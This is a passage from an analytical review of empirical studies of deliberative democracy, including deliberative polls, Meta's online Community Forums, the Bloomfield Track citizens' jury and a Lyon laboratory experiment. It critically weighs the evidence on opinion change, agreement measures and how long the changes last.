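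Participants did not generally come to agree on a favourite. List and colleagues measured agreement with an index equal to the chance that two randomly drawn participants have the same first choice. The index rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. In the SWEPCO poll, where wind and solar had been far ahead, it fell from 0.519 to 0.369. S tended to rise more on issues where agreement on the first choice fell, but with only thirteen issues, the correlation of −0.31 is too weak to show a real connection.

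### How much the rise in S can show

The margins of error are rough because no standard formula applies when researchers choose whichever line fits best and the best line may change between surveys. List and colleagues treat the lines as fixed and assume no correlation between S before and S after, which probably overstates the error. Even so, the change in S is statistically significant by the usual test on nine of the thirteen issues. The thirteen tests are not independent, however, because six of the nine polls asked Texans much the same question.

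Salience is also mixed up with the number of options. All three high-salience issues had three options, so S started high and had little room to rise, while every other issue had four or five. List and colleagues respond by rescaling S so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest:

S′ = (S − S_min) / (1 − S_min).

The average changes in S′ are 0.212, 0.149 and −0.014 for low, moderate and high salience, so the pattern still holds. A high-salience issue with four or five options would be a better test.

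A further problem is that, by the published counts, only 149 of the 232 SWEPCO participants had a single first choice before deliberation, compared with 224 afterwards. The rest presumably tied some options or left them unranked. S is a share of all 232 participants, of whom about 94 fitted the best line before deliberation and 129 after. As a share of those with a single first choice, however, that is a fall from 63% to 58%. By the same calculation, the rise disappears in four of the six Texas policy polls, and the average rise over all thirteen issues falls from 0.10 to about 0.05. The calculation is approximate, because someone with two joint favourites next to each other on the line can still count as fitting it. But it suggests that a good part of the rise came from people who had no clear favourite and then formed one, which is a real change, though different from coming to see the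 options along a common line.

A high S also does not show that people share a dimension. In the SWEPCO poll, the best line before and after ran from new fossil fuel plants through wind and solar and then conservation to buying power from elsewhere. This is hardly an order from cheap to clean. Anyone who ranks the two middle options above the two outer ones fits this line, whatever their reasons. S can therefore rise because more people dislike the same options, even while their favourites become more varied, and an index of first choices would not detect this. Sahrani makes a related point about Rad and Roy's simulations, in which S can rise although the model has no shared dimension.

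S may also have risen because participants copied politicians. If people adopt the rankings typical of the leaders they identify with, and those rankings are close to single-peaked, S will rise without much thought. List and colleagues reply that participants learned a great deal, with average scores on the factual questions rising by 22 percentage points, and that S rose most among those who knew most at the end. The more and less knowledgeable halves differed in S by only 0.026 before deliberation and by 0.121 afterwards, so most of the later gap was not there at the start. This makes pure copying less likely, but people who know a lot about politics are also the best placed to know what their own side's leaders think. The randomised order of topics in New Haven does suggest that most of the rise on revenue sharing came from the event itself.

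Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object to the theory behind the three steps. They argue that agreement on a dimension becomes "a highly demanding condition" once all its requirements are explicit, and leaves little room for pluralism, though it may sound modest next to agreement on a decision. In the energy example, participants must agree that the choice is about cost and the environment, agree on where each option lies, and then let nothing else affect their rankings. Someone who also cares about local jobs might reasonably rank coal first, wind second and gas last, if the gas would come from far away.

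The polls give a partial answer, because a group can avoid cycles without everyone fitting one line, and S rose even on issues with no obvious order. But the results for the electricity goals support Ottonelli and Porello. With five goals to rank, only about a third of participants fitted any single line after a weekend of discussion. This seems to reflect how many different things people want from an electricity company more than a failure to deliberate.

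### Whether the changes last

List and colleagues took their second measurement at the end of the event, but America in One Room followed its participants for longer. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questionnaires. The results show how long opinions last, but they are not direct evidence about Condorcet winners or S, because participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 instead of ranking competing options.

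In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined the 26 proposals that most divided Republicans from Democrats into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores were as follows:

| Topic | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
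| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The control group hardly changed over the weekend. Ten months later, most of the participants' movement had disappeared, with health care as the main exception. Once Fishkin and colleagues allow for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out". They don't regard this as a failure, because a public consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. But a decision taken on the last day of the weekend could differ from one the same people would take the following summer.

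Voting intentions differed more. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group, the figures were 44.6% and 40.8%, a gap of 3.8 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own political opinions.

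However, the two groups differed from the start. Participants were more likely to have a degree, less likely to be Republicans, and on average a third of a point more liberal on the policy score. To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues built a statistical model of how people in the control group intended to vote, based on 2019 data about them, and applied it to the participants. The model's predictions were close for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with scores between 3 and 5, just left of the midpoint. This suggests that the initial differences do not explain the whole gap. Even so, the change in votes outlasted the change in policy views, so it is hard to interpret as people sticking to what they had concluded in Dallas.

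A later edition, on climate and energy, took place online in 2021 with an automated moderator, 962 participants and 661 controls. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) that a year later, participants who considered climate important to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress than participants who did not. In the control group, the importance of climate made hardly any difference. This is evidence that participants connected the issue to their vote, but it doesn't show how well their opinions on the 72 questions lasted.

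The strongest evidence that opinions can last comes from the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study on voting and elections, which resurveyed more than 500 participants and a control group after three months. Support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions on their release from prison rose from 50% to 65% during the event and was still 58% three months later. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for random audits of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. The lab reports that all these changes differed significantly from those in the control group over the same three months, but it does not give the control group's percentages. It also lists only policy changes that passed this test, so the examples may overstate how well opinions last in general.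 Three months is also a much shorter wait than ten months, and the 2019 participants had gone home to a presidential campaign fought over many of the topics they had discussed.

More recent evidence is thinner. In a 2025 conference paper, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu followed up on a July 2024 poll of more than 400 young people, surveying participants again before and after that year's election. The abstract reports "some persistent opinion changes" but gives no figures. A 2025 event in Pennsylvania, with 175 voters, produced some of the largest shifts in the series. Support for military aid to Taiwan if China invaded rose from 35% to 69%, according to *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, an announcement from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. The announcement reports neither a control group nor a later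 survey.

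## Online forums with control groups: the Meta Community Forums of 2022 and 2023

Meta, which owns Facebook, held large online deliberative polls called Community Forums in 2022 and 2023. Both had large control groups.

The first forum, in December 2022, asked what the owners of virtual-reality platforms should do about bullying and harassment, especially in private, members-only spaces. The second, in October 2023, asked how AI chatbots should behave, for example whether they should draw on a user's past conversations. *Beyond Polarization* analyses the answers of the people who completed both surveys.

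| | 2022 forum | 2023 forum |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32 | 4 |
| Participants | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| Control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Opinion questions | 71 | 44 |

(The article's abstract can be read as if both forums covered 32 countries, but the second took place only in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.)

The forums followed the format of other deliberative polls, except that the small groups met by video, for up to four sessions. Software ran the discussions, giving each speaker up to 45 seconds at a time. The control group did not receive the briefing materials. Everyone answered the opinion questions on a scale from 0 to 10 or chose "no opinion".

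For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov asked people whether they were interested before dividing those who were into invitees and controls, so the controls were not people who had declined an invitation. But *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 38.9% of the invitees took part, while 73.8% of the controls completed the second survey, so the two groups may still have differed. Before the event, their average answers differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals in Germany and on at most three in each of the other countries.

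### How far the averages moved

Chang and colleagues compared the change in participants' average ratings with the change in the control group's, for 36 proposals in each of the four countries. The two changes differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. The largest difference was in Brazil, on whether chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed. Participants' average rating fell from 5.1, just above the middle of the scale, to about 4.0, while the control group's stayed near 5.8.

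The 2022 forum moved support for several proposals by about ten points, but rarely across 50%. The Deliberative Democracy Lab, which designed both forums with Meta, gives before-and-after figures for nine proposals in *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, and support for removing spaces with repeated bullying rose from 39% to 43%. Only the proposal to stop creators of such spaces from making money from them went from minority to majority support (49% to 54%). The announcement gives no comparable figures for the control group.

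The participants did not decide anything themselves. Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results helped shape "some of the most foundational choices" in the design of its AI products. To check this, an outsider would need to know what Meta would have built if the participants had reached different conclusions.

### Who stands above whom

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds in opposite directions. To detect such changes, *Beyond Polarization* measures what it calls opinion mixing, or how much people's order on an opinion scale changes. It uses Kendall's tau, but ranks people instead of options. For each question, the researchers rank all respondents by their answers in the first survey and again in the second, then count the pairs of people whose order changed. A lower tau means more mixing.

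Suppose that four people rate a proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| | Anna | Ben | Clara | David | Average | Variance | Number above 5 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6.7 | 1 | |
| Second survey, if all rise by four | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Second survey, if they draw together | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.3 | 0 | 1 |
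| Second survey, if neighbours change places | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6.7 | 1 | 0.33 |

If all four rise by four points, a proposal that three people opposed now has three supporters, but tau is 1 because the four are still in the same order. If Anna changes places with Ben, and Clara with David, all four have changed their answers and two of the six pairs have changed order. Tau falls to 0.33, although the average, the spread of opinion and the number of supporters are the same as before. Opinion mixing therefore shows whether individuals moved relative to one another, which the average and the variance cannot show, but it does not show whether a group would decide differently.

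With only eleven possible answers and thousands of respondents, many people tie. The researchers break ties by adding a small random number, between 0 and 0.1, to each person's answers, using the same number for that person in both surveys. If Anna and Ben both answer 5 the first time and both answer 7 the second time, whoever drew the larger number ranks higher both times, so the pair counts as unchanged. If they tie in only one survey, the random numbers decide their order there, and the pair is equally likely to count as changed or unchanged.

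Because of this rule, tau can fall even when nobody has overtaken anybody. Suppose Ben answers 8 and Clara 10 in the first survey, and Ben later moves to 10. The random numbers will then put Ben ahead of Clara half the time. On a popular proposal, a general rise in support that brings many people to 10 can therefore look like a small amount of mixing.

### Small differences on nearly every question

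The participants' answers changed order more than the control group's on almost every question. Tau was lower among participants on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and 41 of 44 in 2023 (93%).

| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that changed order, at that tau | 37.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% | 30.8% |
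| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

If people had answered the second survey at random, about half of all pairs would have changed order. In the 2022 control group, about 35% of pairs changed order without briefing or discussion. The figure for participants was only 2.4 percentage points higher, and in 2023 the gap was 2.9 points. More than nine-tenths of the reordering among participants would therefore probably have happened without deliberation. A study without a control group would have reported a tau of 0.25 and might have concluded that deliberation had greatly changed people's opinions.

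Variance in the control groups fell on all but three questions over the two forums, so people who merely answer a questionnaire twice tend to end up slightly closer together. Part of the small rise in agreement in Rotterdam could have arisen the same way. Among the forum participants, variance fell on most questions but rose on 28 of the 71 in 2022, and the size of the change differed much more between questions than it did in the control groups. The event seems to have brought people together on some issues and driven them apart on others.

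The number of questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same people answered all 71 questions in 2022, so if the participants were for any reason a little less consistent than the controls, tau would be lower on nearly all of them. The article's margins of error come from resampling the questions and not the people, so they don't measure how much the result might vary with a different set of participants.

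The article also reports that participants "softened" their stances, meaning that people who started towards either end of the scale tended to move back towards the middle. Its measure is the correlation between a person's first answer and the change in that answer, with the sign reversed. The median was 0.591 for participants and 0.582 for controls in 2022, and 0.564 and 0.526 in 2023. But this is largely the same finding in another form. If the variance is the same in both surveys, and r is the ordinary correlation between people's first and second answers, then

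softening = √((1 − r) / 2).

Anything that makes the second answers harder to predict from the first increases softening, and completely random answers would produce a value of 0.71.

### Reconsideration or noise

*Beyond Polarization* suggests that the extra mixing reflects "genuine reconsideration". That is plausible, but participants may also have answered less carefully the second time, after a weekend of video calls. Carelessness alone does not fit all the results, because it would tend to increase the variance, and in 2023 the participants' variance fell by more than the control group's.

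A combination of growing agreement and ordinary inconsistency fits better. Suppose people's answers vary by a point or so from day to day. Two people with settled views of 3 and 8 will almost never change order by chance. If discussion brings their views to 5 and 6, their answers will often change order even though their underlying views have not. Convergence therefore leaves tau unaffected only if people answer without error.

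The researchers also calculate tau over all the participants in a forum, even though each country deliberated separately. If every German moves up by one point and no Spaniard moves, many German-Spanish pairs will change order, although nobody's rank has changed relative to anyone they could have talked to. Calculating tau within each country would remove this effect.

A third survey would help separate reconsideration from noise. If participants answered the second survey carelessly, their second answers should predict their third answers worse than the control group's do, while their first answers should still predict the third well. If they had reconsidered and settled on a new view, their second answers should predict the third well and their first answers should predict it badly. The 2021 America in One Room poll on climate and energy had a third survey a year later, according to *The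 Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, but a gap of a week or two would be better, because after a year a change of mind that has faded looks much like noise. Researchers could also ask the same question twice in one survey, using different words, and compare how consistently participants and the control group answer.

The measure leaves out anyone who chose "no opinion" in either survey, so it misses the opinions that the event helped people form. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, but only from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls.

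Even if all the extra mixing is real, some of it may have come from the briefings, the panels or participants' own use of the technology. Chang and colleagues report that in 2023, the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country during the study.

### What people heard in the discussions

To study the discussions themselves, the researchers used transcripts from Shaping Our Future, an online deliberative poll of American students held in May 2021. The Carolina Center for Public Service's *Carolina students help shape America’s future* describes how participants joined through their colleges. They were therefore not a random sample of young people. The event had no control group, but the researchers could match each group's transcript to its members' survey answers. The data cover 617 participants and 116 group discussions, 60 on three electoral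 reforms and 56 on five climate and economic proposals, such as a wealth tax and a cash grant of $1,000 a month for every adult.

The researchers used OpenAI's language models to score 6,232 statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal (0 for opposition, 1 for neutral, 2 for support), how well the speaker justified the point, and how new the point was. They then averaged the scores for each proposal in each group, which gave 460 cases, and tested whether these averages predicted the change in the group's average opinion. They adjusted for the group's starting opinion, the length of the discussion and differences between proposals.

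Groups' opinions moved in the direction of what their members said. Each additional point of average support among speakers was associated with a 1.60-point rise in group opinion on the scale from 0 to 10. For example, the model predicts that opinion will rise 0.8 points more in a group with average support of 1.5 than in a group with an average of 1, where most speakers were neutral.

Justification strengthened this link, which rose from 1.60 to about 2.07 in groups that scored one point above average for justification on a 1-to-5 scale. Novelty made no detectable difference, and *Beyond Polarization* concludes that organisers should encourage giving reasons more than introducing new information.

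That advice is stronger than the estimates support. The estimated effect of novelty on the link is −0.12, with a 95% interval from about −0.69 to 0.45, so novelty could matter nearly as much as the 0.47 estimated for justification. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the difference between them is not statistically significant either. "Justification" is also defined narrowly. The model scored whether a statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a careful argument from principle might score lower than a vivid personal story.

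The scores for support seem reasonably sound. Four graduate students rated 40 of the statements, and all four agreed on only 15, so people find the task hard too. The researchers then compared the model's rating and each student's rating with the average of the other three students. The model was closer in 36 cases, the student was closer in 10, and they tied in 114. The article describes no such check of its justification and novelty scores, which use a method from earlier work.

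### Arguments addressed to one person

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, found a similar pattern among individuals rather than groups. Westwood analysed 264 participants in 15 groups from a January 2004 online deliberative poll, in which groups of about 16 people discussed national issues over five hours of voice chat. Human coders recorded whom each statement addressed and how well the speaker justified it. Of the 821 statements addressed to a particular person, nearly 90% included some justification, compared with 69% of the 1,511 addressed to the whole group.

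Westwood then counted how many justified remarks each person received from more liberal and more conservative members. On all four issues tested, each remark from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Remarks from more conservative members were associated with shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the other direction on three of the issues, and with no clear change on the fourth. How much people learned during the event did not predict how much their opinions changed. Westwood suggests this may be because people already held firm views on such prominent issues.

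The two studies tested different things, so this may not support the finding that justification matters and novelty does not. Westwood's model counts only justified remarks, so it cannot show whether unjustified ones would have had less effect. The coders found too few remarks at some levels of justification to compare the levels usefully.

The method could also produce the main result without any persuasion. Someone who starts at the most conservative answer can hear only from more liberal members and can move only in the liberal direction. Such a person will tend to do both, even if nobody's arguments have any effect. Westwood's model controls for how far people started from their group's median and which party they supported, but not for which side of the median they started on. The study of Shaping Our Future does control for starting opinions.

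That study has a different weakness. Participants took the first survey before they read the briefing materials, so their opinions may have changed before anyone spoke. If the materials persuaded them to support a wealth tax, they would have spoken in favour of it and rated it higher at the end, and the discussion would seem to have caused a change that the materials produced.

The researchers' best answer comes from the people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of each group. Their opinions also moved with the support they heard, by 1.19 points for each point of support, and justification strengthened the link here too. Since the organisers assigned people to groups at random, there is no obvious reason why the briefing would have persuaded silent members in the same groups where it persuaded the speakers. But people do not fall silent at random. Someone persuaded by the briefing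 may see no need to speak if three others have already made the point, and it will then look as if those three persuaded them.

To find out whether arguments change minds, researchers would have to randomly assign the arguments each group hears. For instance, a trained speaker could make the same case for a wealth tax in every group but give an example in only a randomly chosen half of the groups.

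## Reading or talking: the Bloomfield Track jury and the New Haven experiment

Surveys taken only before and after a deliberative event cannot separate the effects of reading, expert evidence and conversation. Researchers therefore added a survey partway through a citizens' jury in Queensland in 2000 and a deliberative poll in Connecticut in 2002.

### A road through the rainforest

The Bloomfield Track is a rough 30-kilometre road through the Daintree rainforest in northern Queensland. Protesters tried to stop its construction in the 1980s, some of them buried up to their necks. Fifteen years later, environmental groups still wanted to close it, while people in the remote communities at its northern end saw it as their link to the outside world.

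In January 2000, researchers from the Australian National University asked twelve randomly selected residents of the region to recommend what to do with the Bloomfield Track. The jurors spent a day visiting the track, two days hearing and questioning witnesses, and a final day discussing the evidence and writing their report (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005, *Deliberation in the Wilderness*). Each juror privately ranked five options at the start and again at the end.

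| Option | First choices before | First choices after | Place in group ranking before | Place in group ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface it with bitumen | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Upgrade it for ordinary cars | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Stabilise the trouble spots | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Close it | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

(The group rankings here come from pairwise majorities among the jurors' rankings. Niemeyer and Blamey's table puts upgrading second at the start, although ten of the twelve jurors preferred leaving the track as it was.)

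Closing the track went from last place to first. Jurors reversed about four of the ten pairs of options on average, with a range of one to nine. They also agreed much more, as their average distance from the median ranking fell from 2.9 swaps to 1.2, whereas in Rotterdam it fell by only 0.06. With the options in the obvious order from bitumen to closure, nine rankings were single-peaked before and ten after, so most jurors already saw the options in this order and changed their position along it.

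In the end, seven jurors recommended closing the track in stages over 10 to 15 years, and five recommended keeping it open with strict regulation and no upgrades.

### Deliberation within

The researchers measured jurors' beliefs and values at the start, at the end of the third day and at the end of the fourth. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. They conclude that much of deliberation happens inside a person's own mind, and they call this "deliberation within". A juror listening to a witness can weigh the evidence, compare it with what other people have said and reconsider a position without speaking. Goodin (2003) applies the idea to whole countries, where millions of people cannot all talk to one another but each can imagine what others would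 say.

In Niemeyer and Blamey's account of the jury, the bus fell behind schedule on the first day and had to turn round on the steepest part of the track, ten kilometres short of the river. The jurors got out and stood on fresh concrete in the middle of the rainforest. One said later, "I didn't really learn much new but the site visit was good", because it had drawn attention to the area's international importance. Another, who had driven the track years before, noticed how much the forest had grown back and came to think it was fairly resilient. Damage to the reef had been the environmentalists' most powerful argument, but witnesses then told the jurors that researchers had found no evidence of it. They also said that the state was already surfacing an alternative inland route.

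The study does not show that the jurors' rankings changed mainly in the information phase. In the abstract of the thesis *Deliberation in the wilderness*, Niemeyer explains that the jurors ranked the policy options only before and after deliberation. Their beliefs and values were measured three times, and these changed comparatively little but had "a dramatic impact on policy preferences". A small change of belief on the last day could therefore have moved closure up several places in a juror's ranking.

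The jurors also talked a good deal during the information phase. The timetable for the second and third days set aside four hours for them to meet by themselves, and they had up to 20 minutes after each presentation to discuss it and agree on questions. Their private thinking may also have depended on the discussion to come, since people who expect to defend their views to eleven others have a reason to listen carefully.

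The order of the phases is a further problem. Information always came first, so by the fourth day the jurors had already heard most of the arguments and there was less left to change their minds. If they had discussed the track before hearing the witnesses, the discussion might have had the larger effect. To find out, researchers would need several juries, with the order randomly assigned.

With only one jury, chance events also matter. Niemeyer and Blamey point out that if the bus had kept to its schedule, the jurors would have seen how isolated the northern communities were, which might have strengthened the case for the road. Two community groups also refused to give evidence. Closure beat the status quo by seven to five, so the result would have been a tie if one more juror had preferred to leave the track open.

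### Two topics in two orders

The Connecticut study solves the problem of order by using two topics. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into the New Haven deliberative poll on the airport and revenue sharing. They randomly chose eight of the sixteen small groups (64 people) to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight (68 people) discussed them in the opposite order. Everyone answered the questionnaire by telephone before the event, on paper after the morning session, and again on Sunday.

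By the second survey, both halves had received the same invitation and briefing materials, had been able to talk to friends and family, and had spent a morning in discussion with strangers. They differed only in the topic they discussed. If the half that discussed revenue sharing changed its views on that topic more than the other half did, any difference beyond chance must have come from that session. Switching from telephone to paper can't explain the difference, because both halves switched.

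The researchers combined people's ratings of the options into scores from −1 to 1. On revenue, the table shows how far each half's average score moved away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. On passenger flights, it shows how far the average moved away from expanding them and towards ending them.

| Topic and period | Half that began with revenue sharing | Half that began with the airport |
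|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, first to second survey | 0.313 | −0.012 |
| Revenue sharing, second to third survey | 0.090 | 0.318 |
| Airport, first to second survey | 0.085 | 0.168 |
| Airport, second to third survey | −0.033 | −0.004 |

(The manuscript's text swaps the first two figures; these follow its table.)

On revenue sharing, each half moved by about 0.3 in the period when it discussed the topic and much less in the other period. Each half's group ranking also switched from state incentives to voluntary agreements during the period when that half discussed the topic. Proximity to single-peakedness rose from 0.47 to 0.78 in the half that began with revenue sharing and from 0.56 to 0.63 in the other. This is unusually good evidence that sessions at a deliberative event can change a group's decision.

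The session affected some opinions about revenue sharing more than others. On a separate score that compared voluntary or encouraged sharing with compulsory sharing, the half that had discussed the topic moved by 0.085 in the first period and the other half moved by 0.039. This difference could easily be due to chance.

On the airport, the first session made a statistically insignificant difference of 0.083. When the second half discussed the airport on Saturday afternoon, its average opinion hardly moved. Most of the change had happened by the second survey in both halves, so Farrar and colleagues attribute it mainly to reading and conversation at home. They suggest that people had less left to learn about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it over the previous year, compared with seven that mentioned revenue sharing. Expanding the service was the Condorcet winner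 throughout.

The contrast between the topics is less certain than it looks. Based on the published standard errors, the effect of the first session could lie between about −0.11 and 0.27 for the airport and between 0.17 and 0.48 for revenue sharing. These ranges overlap, and they would be wider if they accounted for members of the same small group hearing the same discussion. Two topics are also too few to show that public attention explains the difference.

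The experiment isolates the effect of the sessions, but each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. Participants learned a lot, with the share of correct answers on revenue sharing rising by 40 percentage points in the half that discussed it first and by six points in the other half. Talking to other citizens may have changed people's minds, or listening to the experts may have. The New Haven result is therefore compatible with Goodin and Niemeyer's. In both studies, people's views changed when they could question someone who knew about the subject, and neither study compares this with conversation alone.

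### Whether rankings fit reasons

A change in people's rankings does not show that they reasoned well. The 2010 version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* includes a small test of whether people's opinions were consistent with one another. After the event, participants' ratings of the options predicted their rankings better than before for two of the three pairs of options tested, and slightly worse for the third.

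Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, apply a similar idea to whole groups with their Deliberative Reason Index. Calculating it involves four steps:

1. Each participant arranges 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and also ranks the policy options. One statement for the Bloomfield jury was that laying bitumen on the track would benefit the environment.
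2. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similarly the two arranged the statements, which represent the considerations behind a choice.
3. They calculate how similarly the same two people ranked the options.
4. They compare the two results for each pair and combine the comparisons for the whole group. The index is higher when the two levels of agreement match more closely.

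A jury of twelve has 66 pairs of jurors. Three invented pairs illustrate the comparison, where 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on rankings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clara and David | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Emma and Frank | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Clara and David disagree about what to do as much as they disagree about the reasons, so they are as consistent as Anna and Ben. A group can therefore score well without reaching consensus. Emma and Frank mostly want the same policies despite having different views of the issue, which lowers the index.

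Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, including the Bloomfield jury, and found that it rose in the vast majority. It rose most where the organisers had spent time on "group building", which establishes norms for how participants will work together. Group building helped particularly when the issue was complex. When the issue was complex and the organisers had done no group building, telling participants that their conclusions would directly affect policy may have made their reasoning worse.

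The main objection is that the index measures consistency rather than quality, so a group can score well while relying on a false belief. Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately leave the substance of a group's conclusions out of the index to avoid imposing their own view of the right answer. Suppose every juror wrongly believes that the road is killing the reef, and those who care most about the reef are the keenest to close the road. The group would score well because its rankings fit its reasons, even though a marine biologist could show that those reasons are wrong.

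Evidence from the Bloomfield jury supports the objection. Niemeyer and Blamey write that before deliberation, jurors' preferences tended to rest on "fairly casual, yet (inter-subjectively) consistent" readings of political slogans. So the jurors showed some consistency when they had hardly thought about the issue.

The reply is that a high score also requires people to take the relevant considerations into account. If jurors disagree about the rights of the northern communities but ignore those rights when they rank the options, their rankings will not reflect the disagreement, and the index will fall. The index can detect this neglect only if the consideration is on the researchers' list and participants differ on it. If all twelve jurors agree that the communities matter but forget about them when ranking, the index will not detect it.

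Niemeyer and colleagues also argue that mere conformity should not raise the index. This holds if people copy one another's rankings but keep their own views of the issue, as Emma and Frank might have done. But if everyone adopts the most confident speaker's whole outlook, every pair will agree completely on both measures and the group will get the highest possible score. Good reasoning can also lower the score. If Emma wants to close the road to protect the forest and Frank wants to save money on repairs, their agreement counts as inconsistent even if both have thought carefully. The index is best read as a measure of whether a group shares a way of connecting reasons to options.

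### Ten minutes of chat about money

A laboratory experiment can remove most of the information that a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll provides. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) placed 240 people in Lyon in groups of five and asked them to rank seven ways of dividing money within their group. The most unequal division gave the five members €26.50, €16, €11, €5 and €1.50, a total of €60. The most equal gave everyone €11, a total of €55. Each person was randomly assigned a position and kept it throughout. Two "rich" members in each group lost from greater equality, two "poor" members gained, and the "median" member received €11 under every division.

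Everyone ranked the divisions privately three times, knowing that one of their rankings might determine real payments. Between the first and second rankings, 175 people spent ten minutes in a non-binding written group chat. The other 65 learned how many members of their group had put each division first, then spent ten minutes alone writing about the arguments for and against. For the third ranking, the researchers put everyone into new groups, and there was no further discussion.

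Ferreira and colleagues scored each ranking by its Kemeny distance from the most unequal ranking possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the chat, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.71. Seven options make 21 pairs, so the average person's ranking now favoured the more equal division in about four more pairs. The share who put complete equality first rose from 46% to 65%. Among those who wrote alone, the average score rose by only about 0.05, so talking had a larger effect than private reflection in this experiment, and the difference is statistically significant.

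The three rankings allowed the researchers to divide the total change of 0.190 into three parts:

- **Social identity**, or attachment to the group, accounts for 0.091. This is the part of the change that disappeared when people from the chats joined new groups.
- **Social comparison**, or moving towards what seems admirable after learning what others chose, accounts for 0.045. This is the change among people who wrote alone.
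- **Persuasion** by arguments accounts for the remaining 0.054.

The results differed greatly between positions.

| Position | Total change | Social identity | Social comparison | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.013 | 0.070 |
| Median | 0.214 | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| Poor | 0.055 | −0.011 | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| Everyone | 0.190 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.054 |

The estimate for social identity is statistically significant overall and among the rich. The estimates for persuasion and social comparison are not significant separately in any row, but their sum is significant in every row. Ferreira and colleagues therefore treat the division among the three as suggestive. The chats do contain signs of persuasion. Groups made an average of 5.5 arguments about equality and fairness and only 0.5 about efficiency, and rankings moved further towards equality in groups that made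 more equality and fairness arguments. As with the online forum transcripts, this association could arise because people who already favoured equality made more of those arguments.

The labels also depend on assumptions. A rich member who returned to an unequal ranking in the new group may have lost the attachment to the old group, or may have needed someone to repeat the argument, in which case some of the 0.091 is due to persuasion. Some attachment may also have carried over to the new group, which would make the estimate for identity too low. The figure for social comparison includes anything people worked out for themselves while writing, so it cannot be separated from deliberation within. It would help to add a condition in which groups chat about something unrelated, to create attachment without arguments, and another in which people write alone without learning what others chose.

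The experiment was also a favourable setting for talk. Participants had no facts to investigate, they were dividing money among themselves, and nobody had earned a better position. A jury considering a road has much more to learn, and most of the people its decision affects are not on the jury.

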